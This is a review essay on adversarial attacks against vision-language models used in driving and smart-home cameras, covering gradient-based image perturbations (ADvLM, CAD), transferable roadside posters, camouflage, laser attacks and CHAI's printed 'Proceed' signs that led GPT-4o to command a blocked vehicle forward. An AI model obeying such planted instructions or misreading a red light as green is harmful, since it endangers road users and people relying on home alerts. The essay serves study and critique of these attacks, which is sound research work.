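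max_δ Σᵥ Σₜ log P(y* | v + δ, t)

This is the sum over questions from the CroPA experiments with a second sum, over frames.

For the instructions, GPT-4V writes paraphrases, such as "turn left ahead" for "turn left at the intersection". The attack keeps those with the lowest value of

SE(tᵢ) + β · (1 − cos(t, tᵢ))

SE is semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies, and cos is the similarity between word vectors for the original and the paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues want paraphrases with the same meaning but varied wording. With a positive β, however, the printed formula favours wording close to the original, so it probably contains a sign error.

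The attack chooses frames by comparing the model's attention maps. It starts with the first frame and repeatedly adds the one whose map is least like the average of those already chosen, which avoids spending computation on near-duplicates. It also shifts the perspective of the frames so that δ doesn't depend on one exact viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues used six frames for Dolphins, which takes video, and one for DriveLM and LMDrive, which take single images.

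The evidence for using six frames is weak. In a test with different numbers of frames, Dolphins scored 42.31 with four, 39.54 with six and 41.67 with eight, against 42.63 without an attack. If more varied frames helped the attack, four and eight should also have lowered the score by more than they did, so the dip at six may be due to chance.

The cap on pixel changes was 0.1, which on a scale from 0 to 1 equals 25.5 out of 255. Most of the VLM tests above used a lower cap of 16. The attack took 50 steps of 0.004 each, or about 1 out of 255.

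### White-box results

The question-answering tests used expanded versions of the DriveLM-nuScenes and Dolphins benchmarks. LMDrive drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on routes from the LangAuto-Tiny benchmark. This was a closed-loop test, in which the model's commands moved the car and so determined the model's next inputs.

| Measure | No attack | PGD | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, final score | 56.55 | 42.49 | 39.58 |
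| Dolphins, final score | 42.63 | 33.60 | 32.99 |
| LMDrive, infraction score | 0.787 | 0.608 | 0.599 |
| LMDrive, red lights run | 0.654 | 1.321 | 1.473 |
| LMDrive, collisions with vehicles | 0.832 | 1.454 | 2.954 |
| LMDrive, collisions with fixed objects | 1.989 | 5.704 | 6.869 |
| LMDrive, driving off the road | 1.437 | 5.203 | 5.188 |

The final score combines several measures of answer quality. DriveLM's score fell by 16.97 points, or 30%, and Dolphins' fell by 9.64 points, or 23%. Zhang and colleagues report the point reductions as percentages.

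Ordinary PGD did almost as much damage as ADvLM, with a difference of only 0.6 points on Dolphins. Access to the gradients evidently mattered more than ADvLM's features designed for driving, though those features helped more when the wording varied. On DriveLM, ADvLM lowered the score by 17.0 points with one wording per test case, by 11.0 on average with three and by 6.6 with five. PGD lowered it by 14.1, 7.7 and 1.7.

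ADvLM's average effect fell by more than 60% when the number of wordings rose from one to five, though Zhang and colleagues say it stays highly effective. Multiplying each average by the number of wordings gives total reductions of 17.0 points for one wording, 33.0 for three and 33.1 for five. If the five wordings included the earlier three, the attack hardly worked on the other two. But the same calculation for PGD gives 14.1, 23.0 and 8.4, so the sets may have differed, or the scores may be noisy.

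The attack's objective contains a chosen response, but the tests count any deterioration, so none of these scores measures how often the attack could turn "red" into "green". Zhang and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work.

In the closed-loop test, the infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each violation. ADvLM reduced it by 24%, averaged over five runs. The other measures count violations, which CARLA's leaderboard normally reports per kilometre. Red-light violations rose to 2.3 times their original rate, while collisions and off-road driving each rose to about 3.5 times. This looks more like a general loss of control than a specific mistake about traffic lights. In one run, the car veered towards a petrol station. A car that fails to brake also runs red lights, so the higher count does not establish that LMDrive misread any traffic light.

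Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on a real test vehicle that took its commands from Dolphins. They added the noise to the camera images digitally, so this was not a physical attack. The vehicle left its route in 7 of 10 runs with the attack and in none of 10 without it. This suggests a real effect, but with so few runs, the true failure rate under attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The vehicle gave a warning and braked within half a second in only two of the seven failures.

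### From false answers to false paths

Later white-box attacks aim at more specific errors. AdvEDM (2026) makes a model perceive an object that isn't there, or miss one that is, and leaves the rest of the scene alone. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali attribute this choice, in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), to cruder attacks distorting so much of the scene that the model's output becomes invalid. A planner can reject invalid output but may accept an action that is valid but wrong. The paper cites an 86% success rate for AdvEDM on Dolphins.

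*Off the Rails* (2026) attacks planners that generate a path, so its objective needs no target sentence. The attacker uses PGD to alter the input images so that the planned path shifts from the original in a chosen direction. One version penalises forward speed, which makes the car brake abruptly. This resembles the effect of a false red light, although the objective does not refer to traffic lights.

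A driving model that outputs both written reasoning and a path can get either one wrong. *ReasonBreak* (2026) measures both kinds of error, but it makes only small changes to the text, such as typing errors, and doesn't change the images. When the model's output doesn't control the car, the attacker can query the model repeatedly to find the most damaging change. *ReasonBreak* treats the result of this search as an upper bound and doesn't allow the search in its closed-loop test. White-box results on recorded images call for similar caution, because the attacker has as much time as needed for each image.

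### CAD: red into green without the model's parameters

Wang and colleagues call their attack Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD). In their opening figure, a driving VLM correctly answers that the light is red. After the attack, it makes the more dangerous traffic-light error, answering that the light is green and the vehicle may proceed, and the car drives on and crashes. Even the correct answer has a doubtful justification, which is that a vehicle has stopped.

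The attacker needs neither the victim's parameters nor its answers. CAD calculates its gradients on CLIP, a public model that turns images and texts into vectors and places matching ones close together. The attack works backwards from an error:

1. The attacker chooses a wrong driving action, such as moving forward at a red light.
2. GPT-4o writes a false account of the scene that would justify the action, for example that the light is green.
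3. The attack changes the pixels so that CLIP's vector for the image moves towards the vector for this account.

With E for CLIP's image encoder, T for its text encoder, S for cosine similarity and ŷ for the false account, the attacker minimises

0.75 · (1 − S(E(x + δ), T(ŷ))) + 0.05 · L_risk + 0.75 · S(E(x + δ), E(x))

The last term moves the image's vector away from its original position. L_risk separately compares the image with two phrases, "a safe driving scenario" and "an unsafe driving scenario", and rewards changes that reverse which phrase CLIP matches more closely to the image. As in ADvLM, the cap on pixel changes is 0.1.

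| Model | No attack | ADvLM, transferred | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 44.88 | 38.53 | 34.67 |
| DriveLM | 53.55 | 49.33 | 46.32 |
| LLaVA | 45.50 | 44.97 | 36.90 |
| GPT-4o | 47.61 | 45.50 | 33.90 |
| LMDrive, driving score | 49.29 | 46.99 | 39.99 |

CAD lowered every score, including that of GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. The relative losses range from 13.5% for DriveLM to 28.8% for GPT-4o. LLaVA lost 18.9%, though the paper mistakenly repeats DriveLM's 13.5% for it. A smaller change, capped at 0.02 (about 5 out of 255), also had some effect, with Dolphins scoring 40.49.

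CAD lowered DriveLM's final score but not its accuracy, which stayed at 70.00%. The final score fell mainly because the match score dropped from 38.31 to 19.58 and the quality of the written answers declined. An attack can evidently make a model's descriptions worse without making it choose wrong answers more often. White-box ADvLM, by contrast, had lowered DriveLM's accuracy from 71.43% to 52.38%.

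Wang and colleagues describe their attack as untargeted and count a lower score or dangerous driving as success. Their red-to-green picture shows that the error can happen, but they report no success rate for it.

In the closed-loop test, LMDrive's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with the infraction score, fell by 19%. The infraction score fell from 0.86 to 0.77, a modest change given three runs per setting and a reported spread of 0.07 for the unattacked car. The drop in the driving score is better supported, because its spread was below one point both with and without CAD.

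### What transfers between architectures

An attack that only makes a model's answers worse transfers to other models more easily than one that forces a chosen answer, but it usually has less effect on them than on the model it was made for. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, noise made for Dolphins lowered DriveLM's score by 7.5 points, while noise made for DriveLM itself lowered it by 17.0. Noise made for DriveLM lowered Dolphins' score by 3.1 points, compared with 9.6 for noise made for Dolphins. The transferred noise was therefore about a third to a half as effective as noise made for the model under attack.

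How much an attack made on one model lowers another model's score varies with the test. Zhang and colleagues found that noise made on DriveLM lowered LLaVA's score from 48.77 to 30.83, a larger drop than it caused on DriveLM itself. When Wang and colleagues tested ADvLM on LLaVA with different questions, the score fell by only half a point.

In the 2017 experiment, attacks probably transferred well between the two VQA models because the models shared an image encoder. A shared encoder may also help attacks transfer between driving models. CAD uses CLIP to make its images, and Dolphins has a CLIP encoder. When Wang and colleagues replaced CLIP with VLMo, another model that relates images to text, CAD lowered Dolphins' score only to 41.45. But with BLIP, the score was 34.74, almost the same as with CLIP. Strong transfer therefore doesn't require sharing CLIP, but it depends heavily on which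 model replaces it.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tested whether targeted attacks transfer between three models. They placed adversarial posters beside roads in the CARLA driving simulator. At a crosswalk, the poster was meant to make the model recommend accelerating while a pedestrian crossed, an error comparable to falsely reporting a green light. They made each poster for one model, using about 6,000 queries and no gradients, then tested it on the other two. The table gives the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

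| Poster made for | Shown to Dolphins | Shown to OmniDrive | Shown to LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On a simulated highway, transferred posters led models to recommend a right turn towards a barrier in 61.7% to 74.3% of frames. This is the best evidence that a chosen driving error can transfer between current types of driving model. It doesn't show how well a faint change to the whole picture would transfer, since there was no limit on how much the pixels within the poster could be changed. Fernandez and colleagues describe recording each approach and scoring the models' recommendations, so the percentages are not crash rates.

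The paper concludes that OmniDrive's different encoder, EVA-CLIP, partly isolates it from attacks made on the other models, and that attacks transfer better between Dolphins and LeapVAD because both use CLIP-based encoders. The paper's numbers don't support this. It defines the transfer rate as success on the new model divided by success on the model the poster was made for. For LeapVAD's poster on OmniDrive, that is 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but the paper prints 0.85 because it divides by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead. The highway results contain the same mistake.

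With the correction, OmniDrive's average incoming transfer rate at the crosswalk rises from 0.81 to 0.89, the highest of the three. Even in the uncorrected success rates, posters transferred better between OmniDrive and LeapVAD than between Dolphins and LeapVAD, in both directions. But each percentage is based on only five approaches, so differences of a few points between models mean little, and it is safer to conclude that all three models are similarly vulnerable.

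Bin Jahlan and colleagues tested whether an attack on driving videos transfers between models. The attack has two stages, one that alters objects in single frames and one that disrupts the relation between successive frames. They used substitute models to create the altered videos, then showed them to three other models. On 800 videos from the BDD100K dataset, the full attack succeeded in 71% of cases on Video-LLaVA, 84.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% on Dolphins.

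The researchers judge success based only on how much the wording of the model's description changes. They compare the words used before and after the attack and count a success if the overlap is below 0.5. Suppose the first description is "The light is red, so the car must stop" and the second is "The car has to stop because the signal shows red". They share 4 of 13 different words, an overlap of 0.31, so the attack counts as a success although the meaning is the same. If "The traffic light is red" becomes "The traffic light is green", the overlap is 4 out of 6, or 0.67, so the attack counts as a failure, although this is the error that matters at a junction.

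This may also explain why Dolphins looks robust in the study by Bin Jahlan and colleagues, who credit its training on driving scenes. A model that describes every scene in similar phrases will keep a high overlap even if it gets an important detail wrong. Under CAD, Dolphins lost a larger share of its score than DriveLM or LLaVA. A comparison with random noise of the same size would help show how many of the changed descriptions were due to the attack.

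### False red and false green

A false red makes a car stop at a green light, which can cause a rear-end collision if the stop is sudden, because the driver behind may not expect it. A false green sends the car into a junction while crossing traffic has the right of way. This is usually worse, because crossing vehicles may hit the car from the side and their drivers have little time to react.

The consequences of both errors depend on the VLM's role. If it only explains decisions, a false "green" misleads whoever reads the explanation but doesn't move the car. If it advises a planner, the planner may still brake for a crossing vehicle that it detects separately. This doesn't help if the vehicle is hidden or arrives after the car has entered the junction. If the VLM outputs the path, its errors are harder to correct unless another system can override it.

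Whether a correct answer can undo a false one also depends on when it arrives and how fast the car is moving. A car waiting at a red light that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared moves only one metre in the first second, so a correct answer in the next frame can still stop it safely. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres in a second. Even if the software reacts at once and brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, this car needs about 12 metres to stop, so a correct "red" comes too late once the car is closer to the stop line than that.

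### An approach in 22 frames

Suppose a car travels at a steady 50 km/h and starts asking about a red light 30 metres before the junction. It covers the distance in about 2.2 seconds. At 10 images a second, the model answers about 22 times. Suppose also that the attack makes it say "green" with a probability of 95% in each frame, and that the frames are independent. The probability that every answer is "green" is

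0.95²² ≈ 0.32

An attack that almost always works on a single image would therefore fool the model on every image in only about a third of approaches. But if the car follows the majority of the answers, the attacker needs only 12 of the 22 to be false, and the attack would fall short of that in about two of every billion approaches.

The rule for combining answers thus makes one error easier to cause than the other. If the car brakes as soon as the model answers "red" for one frame, an attacker needs a false answer on every frame in a series to cause a false green, but on only one frame to cause a false red. The series can be shorter than 22 frames, because the car passes its last chance to stop after about 13, and the probability of fooling the model on all of those is 51%.

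Independence is doubtful, however, because neighbouring frames show the model almost the same scene, often with the same question and, in ADvLM's case, the same added noise. An attack that works on one frame will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, it fools the model on every frame of an approach or on none. The table compares this extreme case with independence, using 95% and 65%, the latter being near the lower end of Fernandez and colleagues' transfer results.

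| Frames fooled on average | Relation between frames | All 22 fooled | At least 12 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | independent | 32% | over 99.99% |
| 95% | all or none | 95% | 95% |
| 65% | independent | 0.008% | 89% |
| 65% | all or none | 65% | 65% |

Dependence between frames helps an attacker who has to fool all of them and hurts one who needs only a majority. If the frames are fully dependent, the attacker who needs a majority loses about 5 percentage points when the success rate per frame is 95%, and 24 when it is 65%. When a real car approaches a light, the frames would be neither fully dependent nor fully independent. The success rate would also change as the lamp grows in the picture. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a lamp 30 centimetres across is about 10 pixels wide at 30 metres and 29 at 10 metres. These figures don't apply to models such as Dolphins,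 which take several frames together and don't give a separate answer for each one.

Fernandez and colleagues allowed for dependence between frames in their significance tests. Each percentage they reported was based on about 50 frames, with 8 to 12 sampled from each of five approaches. If the correlation between frames from the same approach were 0.5, those 50 frames would be only as informative as about nine independent ones, and the margin of error around a 65% success rate would be about 31 percentage points either way.

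They also report that transferred posters pushed the model's output in the intended direction, by any amount, in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames. They argue that such persistence could defeat safety systems that assume errors are brief. The table supports this for a system that takes a majority vote across frames, but not necessarily for a car that stops at the first frame in which the model answers "red".

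An attacker who alters the camera images digitally also can't prepare a separate attack for each frame in advance, because the next frame doesn't exist until the car has moved. Computing each attack as the frame arrives would have to take no more than a tenth of a second, but the CroPA reproduction needed about seven minutes per image. The attacker can avoid this delay by preparing ADvLM's shared noise in advance, but the same small change then has to work at every distance from the light.

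## From altered pixels to altered roads

Apart from the simulated posters, the image attacks described so far change pixel values after the camera has recorded them. To do this to a car on the road, an attacker has to control the image feed between the camera and the model. The main objection to the traffic-light threat is that someone with that much control can usually do harm more simply. They could replace the picture of a red light with one of a green light, repeat an old frame or cut the feed. If the break-in also gives them control of the steering or brakes, they don't need to deceive the model.

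NVIDIA accepts much of this in its post on turning "stop" into "go". It writes that attackers rarely have access to every pixel of an image. They are more likely to be able to change part of an object, in which case they may not need to hide the change.

A faint change has one advantage over a swapped picture. After a crash, the stored frames would still show a red light, so an investigator might take the false "green" for an ordinary mistake by the model. But this only helps an attacker who already has access to the feed.

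### Who else can alter the image

The objection is strongest for a camera wired directly to a computer in the car. It is weaker for a shared image pipeline, where any person or program with permission to edit the files can alter a picture without access to the vehicle. NVIDIA gives the example of AI agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. An advertiser who controls a banner on a web page controls part of the screenshot but nothing else on the machine. The attacker in Paredes La Torre's shopping test had the same kind of access.

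An attacker doesn't need to break in to a remote service that answers questions about uploaded pictures either, because the sender chooses every pixel. This is a threat only if somebody else relies on the answer. For example, a driver contesting a fine might upload an altered photograph of the junction to an automated claims system. The faint attack works best where nobody looks at the picture, because a clerk who opened the file would see the true colour of the light, which a repainted lamp would have hidden.

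White-box attacks are also useful for measuring worst-case robustness, even if no attacker could carry them out. If the strongest possible attack cannot change an answer within a given budget, no weaker attack with the same budget can. NVIDIA recommends adversarial images for training and evaluating models because programs can generate them automatically.

The measurement covers only changes within the budget of 16 out of 255. A poster or a beam of light alters fewer pixels, but changes them by much more. A model that withstands faint noise may therefore still fail on the road, while one that fails under faint noise may be hard to fool with anything an attacker can put beside a road.

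### "No need to worry"

Two months before Xu and colleagues released their traffic-light picture, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would defeat most such attacks. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs so that YOLO, a model that finds and names objects, would miss the signs. They then printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances to simulate full-size signs a few metres away. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

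| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| The same method in 20 small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the 20-step attack more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres it made almost no difference, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the loss of fine detail with distance. But YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so there were few detections left to suppress. Lu and colleagues also altered a second set of signs to fool a separate sign classifier, and tested YOLO on them. In this set, the one-step attack became stronger with distance. At half a metre, YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it detected 7% and 30%. A pattern therefore seems to work best at a particular distance, not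 always the shortest.

Lu and colleagues then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, running the detector on two frames a second. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They concluded that a car could avoid the error by taking a majority vote over the frames.

None of these attacks had been designed to work from more than one view. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was also partly directed at outputs unrelated to the stop sign. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

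### Optimising for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such patterns exist. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), includes the changes of view in the objective. Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one and y the target answer. Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of distance or a change of brightness. The attacker looks for

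max over x′ of E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

E is the average over all the transformations the attacker expects. d is the distance between the two pictures after the transformation, measured in a colour space where distances roughly match what people perceive, and λ is the weight on that distance. At each step, the attack draws new random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and changes the picture using the average gradient.

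This favours patterns that work everywhere. Suppose, for example, that one pattern gives the target a probability of 99% at 5 metres but only 1% at 10 and 20 metres, while another gives it 60% at all three. The average logarithm is −3.07 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so the attack selects the second. An attack optimised only for 5 metres would select the first.

For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface and t renders the object from a random angle. If the angle and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of the pattern's colours plus a constant, so the gradient can pass from the image back to the pattern.

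Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed two objects, each designed to make a classifier give a randomly chosen wrong answer, and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier called the turtle a "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and gave another wrong answer in 16%. It called the baseball "espresso" in 59% and gave another wrong answer in 31%. In earlier simulations, attacks on 200 combinations of object and target answer succeeded from 83.4% of viewpoints on average.

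These results answered the question that Lu and colleagues had left open, but not their whole argument. Athalye and colleagues attacked an image classifier whose parameters they knew, not a detector in a moving car. They also found that an attack that has to work across a wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. Later in 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry) reported physical objects that fooled detectors. The patterns also generalised well across digital image sequences, though only with large perturbations. The results in Lu and colleagues' first paper still hold for a faint pattern made for a single view.

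In a variant of its demonstration, NVIDIA optimised only the pixels of a white square in the picture, to imitate a sticker. It calls the resulting patches brittle because they depend on exact placement, lighting, shadows and camera noise, and says they would probably fail as real stickers. As a remedy, it recommends expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a patch across many variations of the picture. The brittleness therefore comes from optimising for one fixed picture, so it need not apply to every patch.

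### A poster under the traffic light

The closest physical counterpart to the 2017 picture is in *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025). They attacked YOLO detectors, not VQA models, with full access to the parameters. They put a printed patch directly under a traffic light to try to make the detector classify red as green. They chose this error partly because a stored map would let a car detect a missing light but not a false colour.

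The patches worked on image files from four datasets but gave different results when printed. Pavlitska and colleagues photographed a mobile traffic light, of the kind used at roadworks, from 2 to 10 metres away. They judged success by eye and reported no success rate. One version of the attack included a term that kept the detected box on the real light. This version made the detector read red as green in image files, but when printed it only made the detector miss the red light.

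Without that term, an analysis of the detector found an area at the top of the patch that strongly suggested green. The detector was probably finding a green light on the poster, not misreading the lamp. A car could treat these errors differently, since a second light in an impossible place is easier to reject than a wrong colour on the real one.

A patch 45 centimetres wide lost its effect as the distance grew, while patches of 60 and 75 centimetres worked about equally well at every distance. Posters of that size are easy to see, although passers-by might not know what they are for.

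Pavlitska and colleagues also tested the attack on an automated Audi Q5 in a closed test area. The car's software runs separate detectors on two camera streams and combines their results with earlier frames and a map. They report successful attacks on stationary lights, but found this system harder to fool than a single detector. The car was only 1 to 7 metres from the light, so the test is most relevant to a car waiting at the line or moving slowly towards it.

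### Camouflage on another car

Evidence on VLMs is newer and less settled. In March 2026, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* still described their robustness to physical attacks in driving as unclear.

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, designed a colour pattern that covers a whole vehicle, to attack the VLM of another car that sees it on the road. They optimised the pattern to make the model's internal features for the painted car as different as possible from those for the same car in its normal colours, both in the image encoder and in the layer that passes its output to the language model. The objective contains no target answer.

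The attack on Dolphins changed the model's planning answers in 78% of cases, its predictions in 56% and its scene descriptions in 28%, an average of 54%. The best earlier camouflage averaged 24%. The question "What color is the traffic light?" falls under scene description, the category with the lowest rate, and the camouflage would be painted on a car, not on the light.

Under the paper's formal definition, any change in the output is a success. But a random pattern changed the wording considerably and still scored 0%, so the actual scoring must have been stricter. The attack was stronger at 5 metres (78%) than at 10 metres (56%).

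Kong and colleagues tested what they call a physical attack only on images from the CARLA simulator, not on a real painted car. The camera viewed the vehicle at angles of 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees, apparently from above, and the attack weakened as the angle became smaller. A camera behind a windscreen is almost level with a car 10 metres ahead, so the reported success rates may overstate how well the attack would work in ordinary driving. The rates also come from a white-box attack, and Kong and colleagues leave improving its transfer to other models for future work.

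### Signs that people can read

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that shows the vehicle's camera a sign with an ordinary written instruction, such as "Proceed". The sign needs no hidden pattern. The attacker knows the system's task and instructions and can send it test images, but sees only its outputs, not the model's parameters. The attacker then searches for wording and colours that produce the chosen answer across several pictures of a scene.

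In the driving test, GPT-4o or the open model InternVL answered the questions that DriveLM uses to choose an action. Burbano and colleagues added the signs to the images digitally. In one scene, the vehicle was stopped at a crosswalk while pedestrians crossed, and the sign was meant to make it move. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases on the images used in the search and 81.9% on new ones.

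A separate experiment used printed signs with a robot vehicle. A second robot blocked the vehicle's way, so the correct command was "stop", but the sign was meant to produce "proceed". The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer.

| Test | Model | Without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new pictures, digital sign | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new pictures, digital sign | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
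| Robot, printed sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot, printed sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, printed sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot, printed sign to one side | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large in every test. InternVL's 51.3% is less impressive, because the model gave the attacker's answer in a third of the pictures even without a sign. The robot figures count commands given in response to photographs, not collisions. Burbano and colleagues compared scenes with the signs to scenes without any sign. A sign with harmless text would have been a better control, because it would have shown how much of the effect came from the instruction.

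The wording mattered more than the colours. In attacks meant to make GPT-4o proceed, the full method succeeded in 84.2% of cases, plain lettering in 66.2%, and poorly chosen words in optimised colours in 58.3%.

The error differs from the one in the 2017 traffic-light picture. GPT-4o read the robot's sign correctly and identified a possible collision, but still instructed the vehicle to proceed because it treated the sign as evidence that moving was safe. A person would be unlikely to obey the sign but would also see it, so the attack is easy to notice. However, signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in individual examples, and many bystanders might not understand them.

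### Light aimed at the camera or the signal

An attacker can change a camera's picture with light instead of a printed object. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known traffic-light study of this kind. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image line by line instead of all at once. A laser that flickers while the camera reads the lines can leave a coloured stripe across part of the picture. In *Rolling Colors*, the stripe lay over the traffic light in the picture and could make a recognition system classify red as green or green as red.

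Yan and colleagues report that the attack worked on continuous frames from more than 40 metres away against a moving vehicle. Pavlitska and colleagues, summarising the experiments, write that the attack was better at turning green into red than red into green, which is the more dangerous error. They add that the attacker has to track the moving camera with the laser and synchronise the two. This makes the attack much harder to carry out than putting up a sign.

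In a later attack, a team that included Chen and Rampazzi aimed the laser at the traffic light itself, relying on the reflectors inside it to scatter the beam. Pavlitska and colleagues report a range of up to 25 metres and success rates of up to 100% in an indoor test at low speed. The test covered only the step that names the light's colour, not the one that finds the light in the picture.

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used flickering light on a sign. People see a normal sign, but a camera with a rolling shutter records coloured stripes. The stripes are visible to anyone who looks at the recorded image, unlike the changes in the 2017 attack, which were meant to go unnoticed in the file. If the flicker does not match the shutter's timing, the stripes move across the sign and the model's answer changes from frame to frame.

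These optical studies targeted systems that recognise lights and signs. Their results may not apply to a VLM answering a question about a striped picture, because the model could also use the movement of other cars or a second signal at the junction.

### Tests on production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman printed altered speed limit signs to make a production car's sign reader report a different limit. They had no access to the car's model, so they made the signs using their own classifier and relied on them to fool the car's model too. On a test track, at 30 to 70 km/h, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

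The signs behind this figure were heavily selected. Morgulis and colleagues displayed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen and tested them on a second classifier. They kept about 100 that fooled it from more than 90% of the usable viewpoints and chose the signs to print from those. They also counted a freeze of about a minute in the car's system as a success, so the share of signs that produced the attacker's chosen speed limit may have been below 40%.

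A broader test gave a much lower rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They reproduced three published attacks designed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, and made each with two substitute models. Across the sign types that each car could read, this gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one three times.

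Two combinations succeeded every time and 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car. In the original papers, the same attacks had transferred to other academic models in 51.6% of cases on average. The individual results are uncertain because each combination was run only three times. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as about 63%.

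The drop is probably not due to errors in reproducing the attacks. The reproduced attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases on the models used to make them, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. However, the cars' software is secret and may differ from the substitutes more than academic models differ from one another.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest another reason, which they call spatial memorisation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. By this stricter standard, the success rates of some published attacks fall from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

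Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car the attacks fooled has this memory and the only car without it was never fooled. The low test speed may also have contributed. The cars drove at 5 mph and took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 25 mph they would take 4.5 seconds, so an attack would have to stay effective for much less time.

The protection from memorisation would not carry over to traffic lights because a light, unlike a stop sign, can change before the car passes it. A car that remembered "red" until it had passed the light would stay stopped after the light turned green. Memorisation can even help an attacker who wants to create a false sign, because a single false detection is enough for the car to remember it.

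The tests on production cars also concern dedicated sign-recognition systems, and Wang, Xie and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign, not by how it drove. The tests therefore give no success rate for a VQA model in a production car, but they show that an attack's success on academic models is a poor guide to its success on a particular product.

None of these studies documents an attack on a VQA system in public traffic. Their physical evidence comes from the researchers' own experiments. This does not prove that nobody has tried one. As Burbano and colleagues point out, an attacker can remove a sign afterwards, and a beam of light leaves nothing at the scene. Investigators would need the vehicle's stored images and the model's answers to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

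## Home cameras and assistants

In 2017, Xu and colleagues listed driving, smart-home management and virtual assistants as possible uses of visual question answering. Home assistants now answer questions about live camera pictures for anyone with the right paid subscription.

### What the products answer

Since March 2026, subscribers to the Advanced plan of Google Home Premium have been able to ask what their cameras see at that moment. If someone asks "Are the garbage cans out front?", Google's Gemini assistant checks the doorbell camera and answers. Before March, subscribers could search only past events (Google, 2026). In June, Google extended spoken questions of this kind from the US to every country where Gemini for the home is available (Google, 2026).

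Ben Schoon tried Google Home's Live Search for the 9to5Google article *Google Home ‘Live Search’ uses AI to watch your home*. When he asked "Is there anyone outside my house?", the assistant described the current situation and added clips from the past couple of hours. When he asked where the dogs were, it answered that they were on the living room couch, but only one of the two was.

Amazon's assistant, Alexa+, answers questions about events recorded by the company's Ring cameras. *Use Camera Event Summaries with Alexa+* gives the example "Did you see anyone on my outdoor camera last night?" Alexa can also describe aloud a visitor who rings the doorbell, for instance as a pizza delivery man, according to *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+*.

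Some Ring features rely on a model's description without anyone asking a question. One sends alerts only when something unexpected happens, and it learns from the text descriptions that Ring's AI writes for each video (Ring, 2026). An altered image that led to an ordinary description might therefore suppress an alert.

### From an answer to an action

A camera image can also set off other devices. Since May 2026, Google's customers have been able to describe an event in ordinary words, such as "Car door left open" or "Person takes out the trash", and choose what happens when a camera detects it.

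The actions in Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* include locking a door, arming a security system and turning a camera off, but not unlocking a door or disarming an alarm. The only door or gate on the list that an automation can open is an automatic chicken coop's. A camera image might still be able to unlock a front door, because an automation can also issue a "Hey Google" voice command, and the list gives no limits on those commands. Amazon's help pages on its camera features describe only spoken answers, announcements and video clips.

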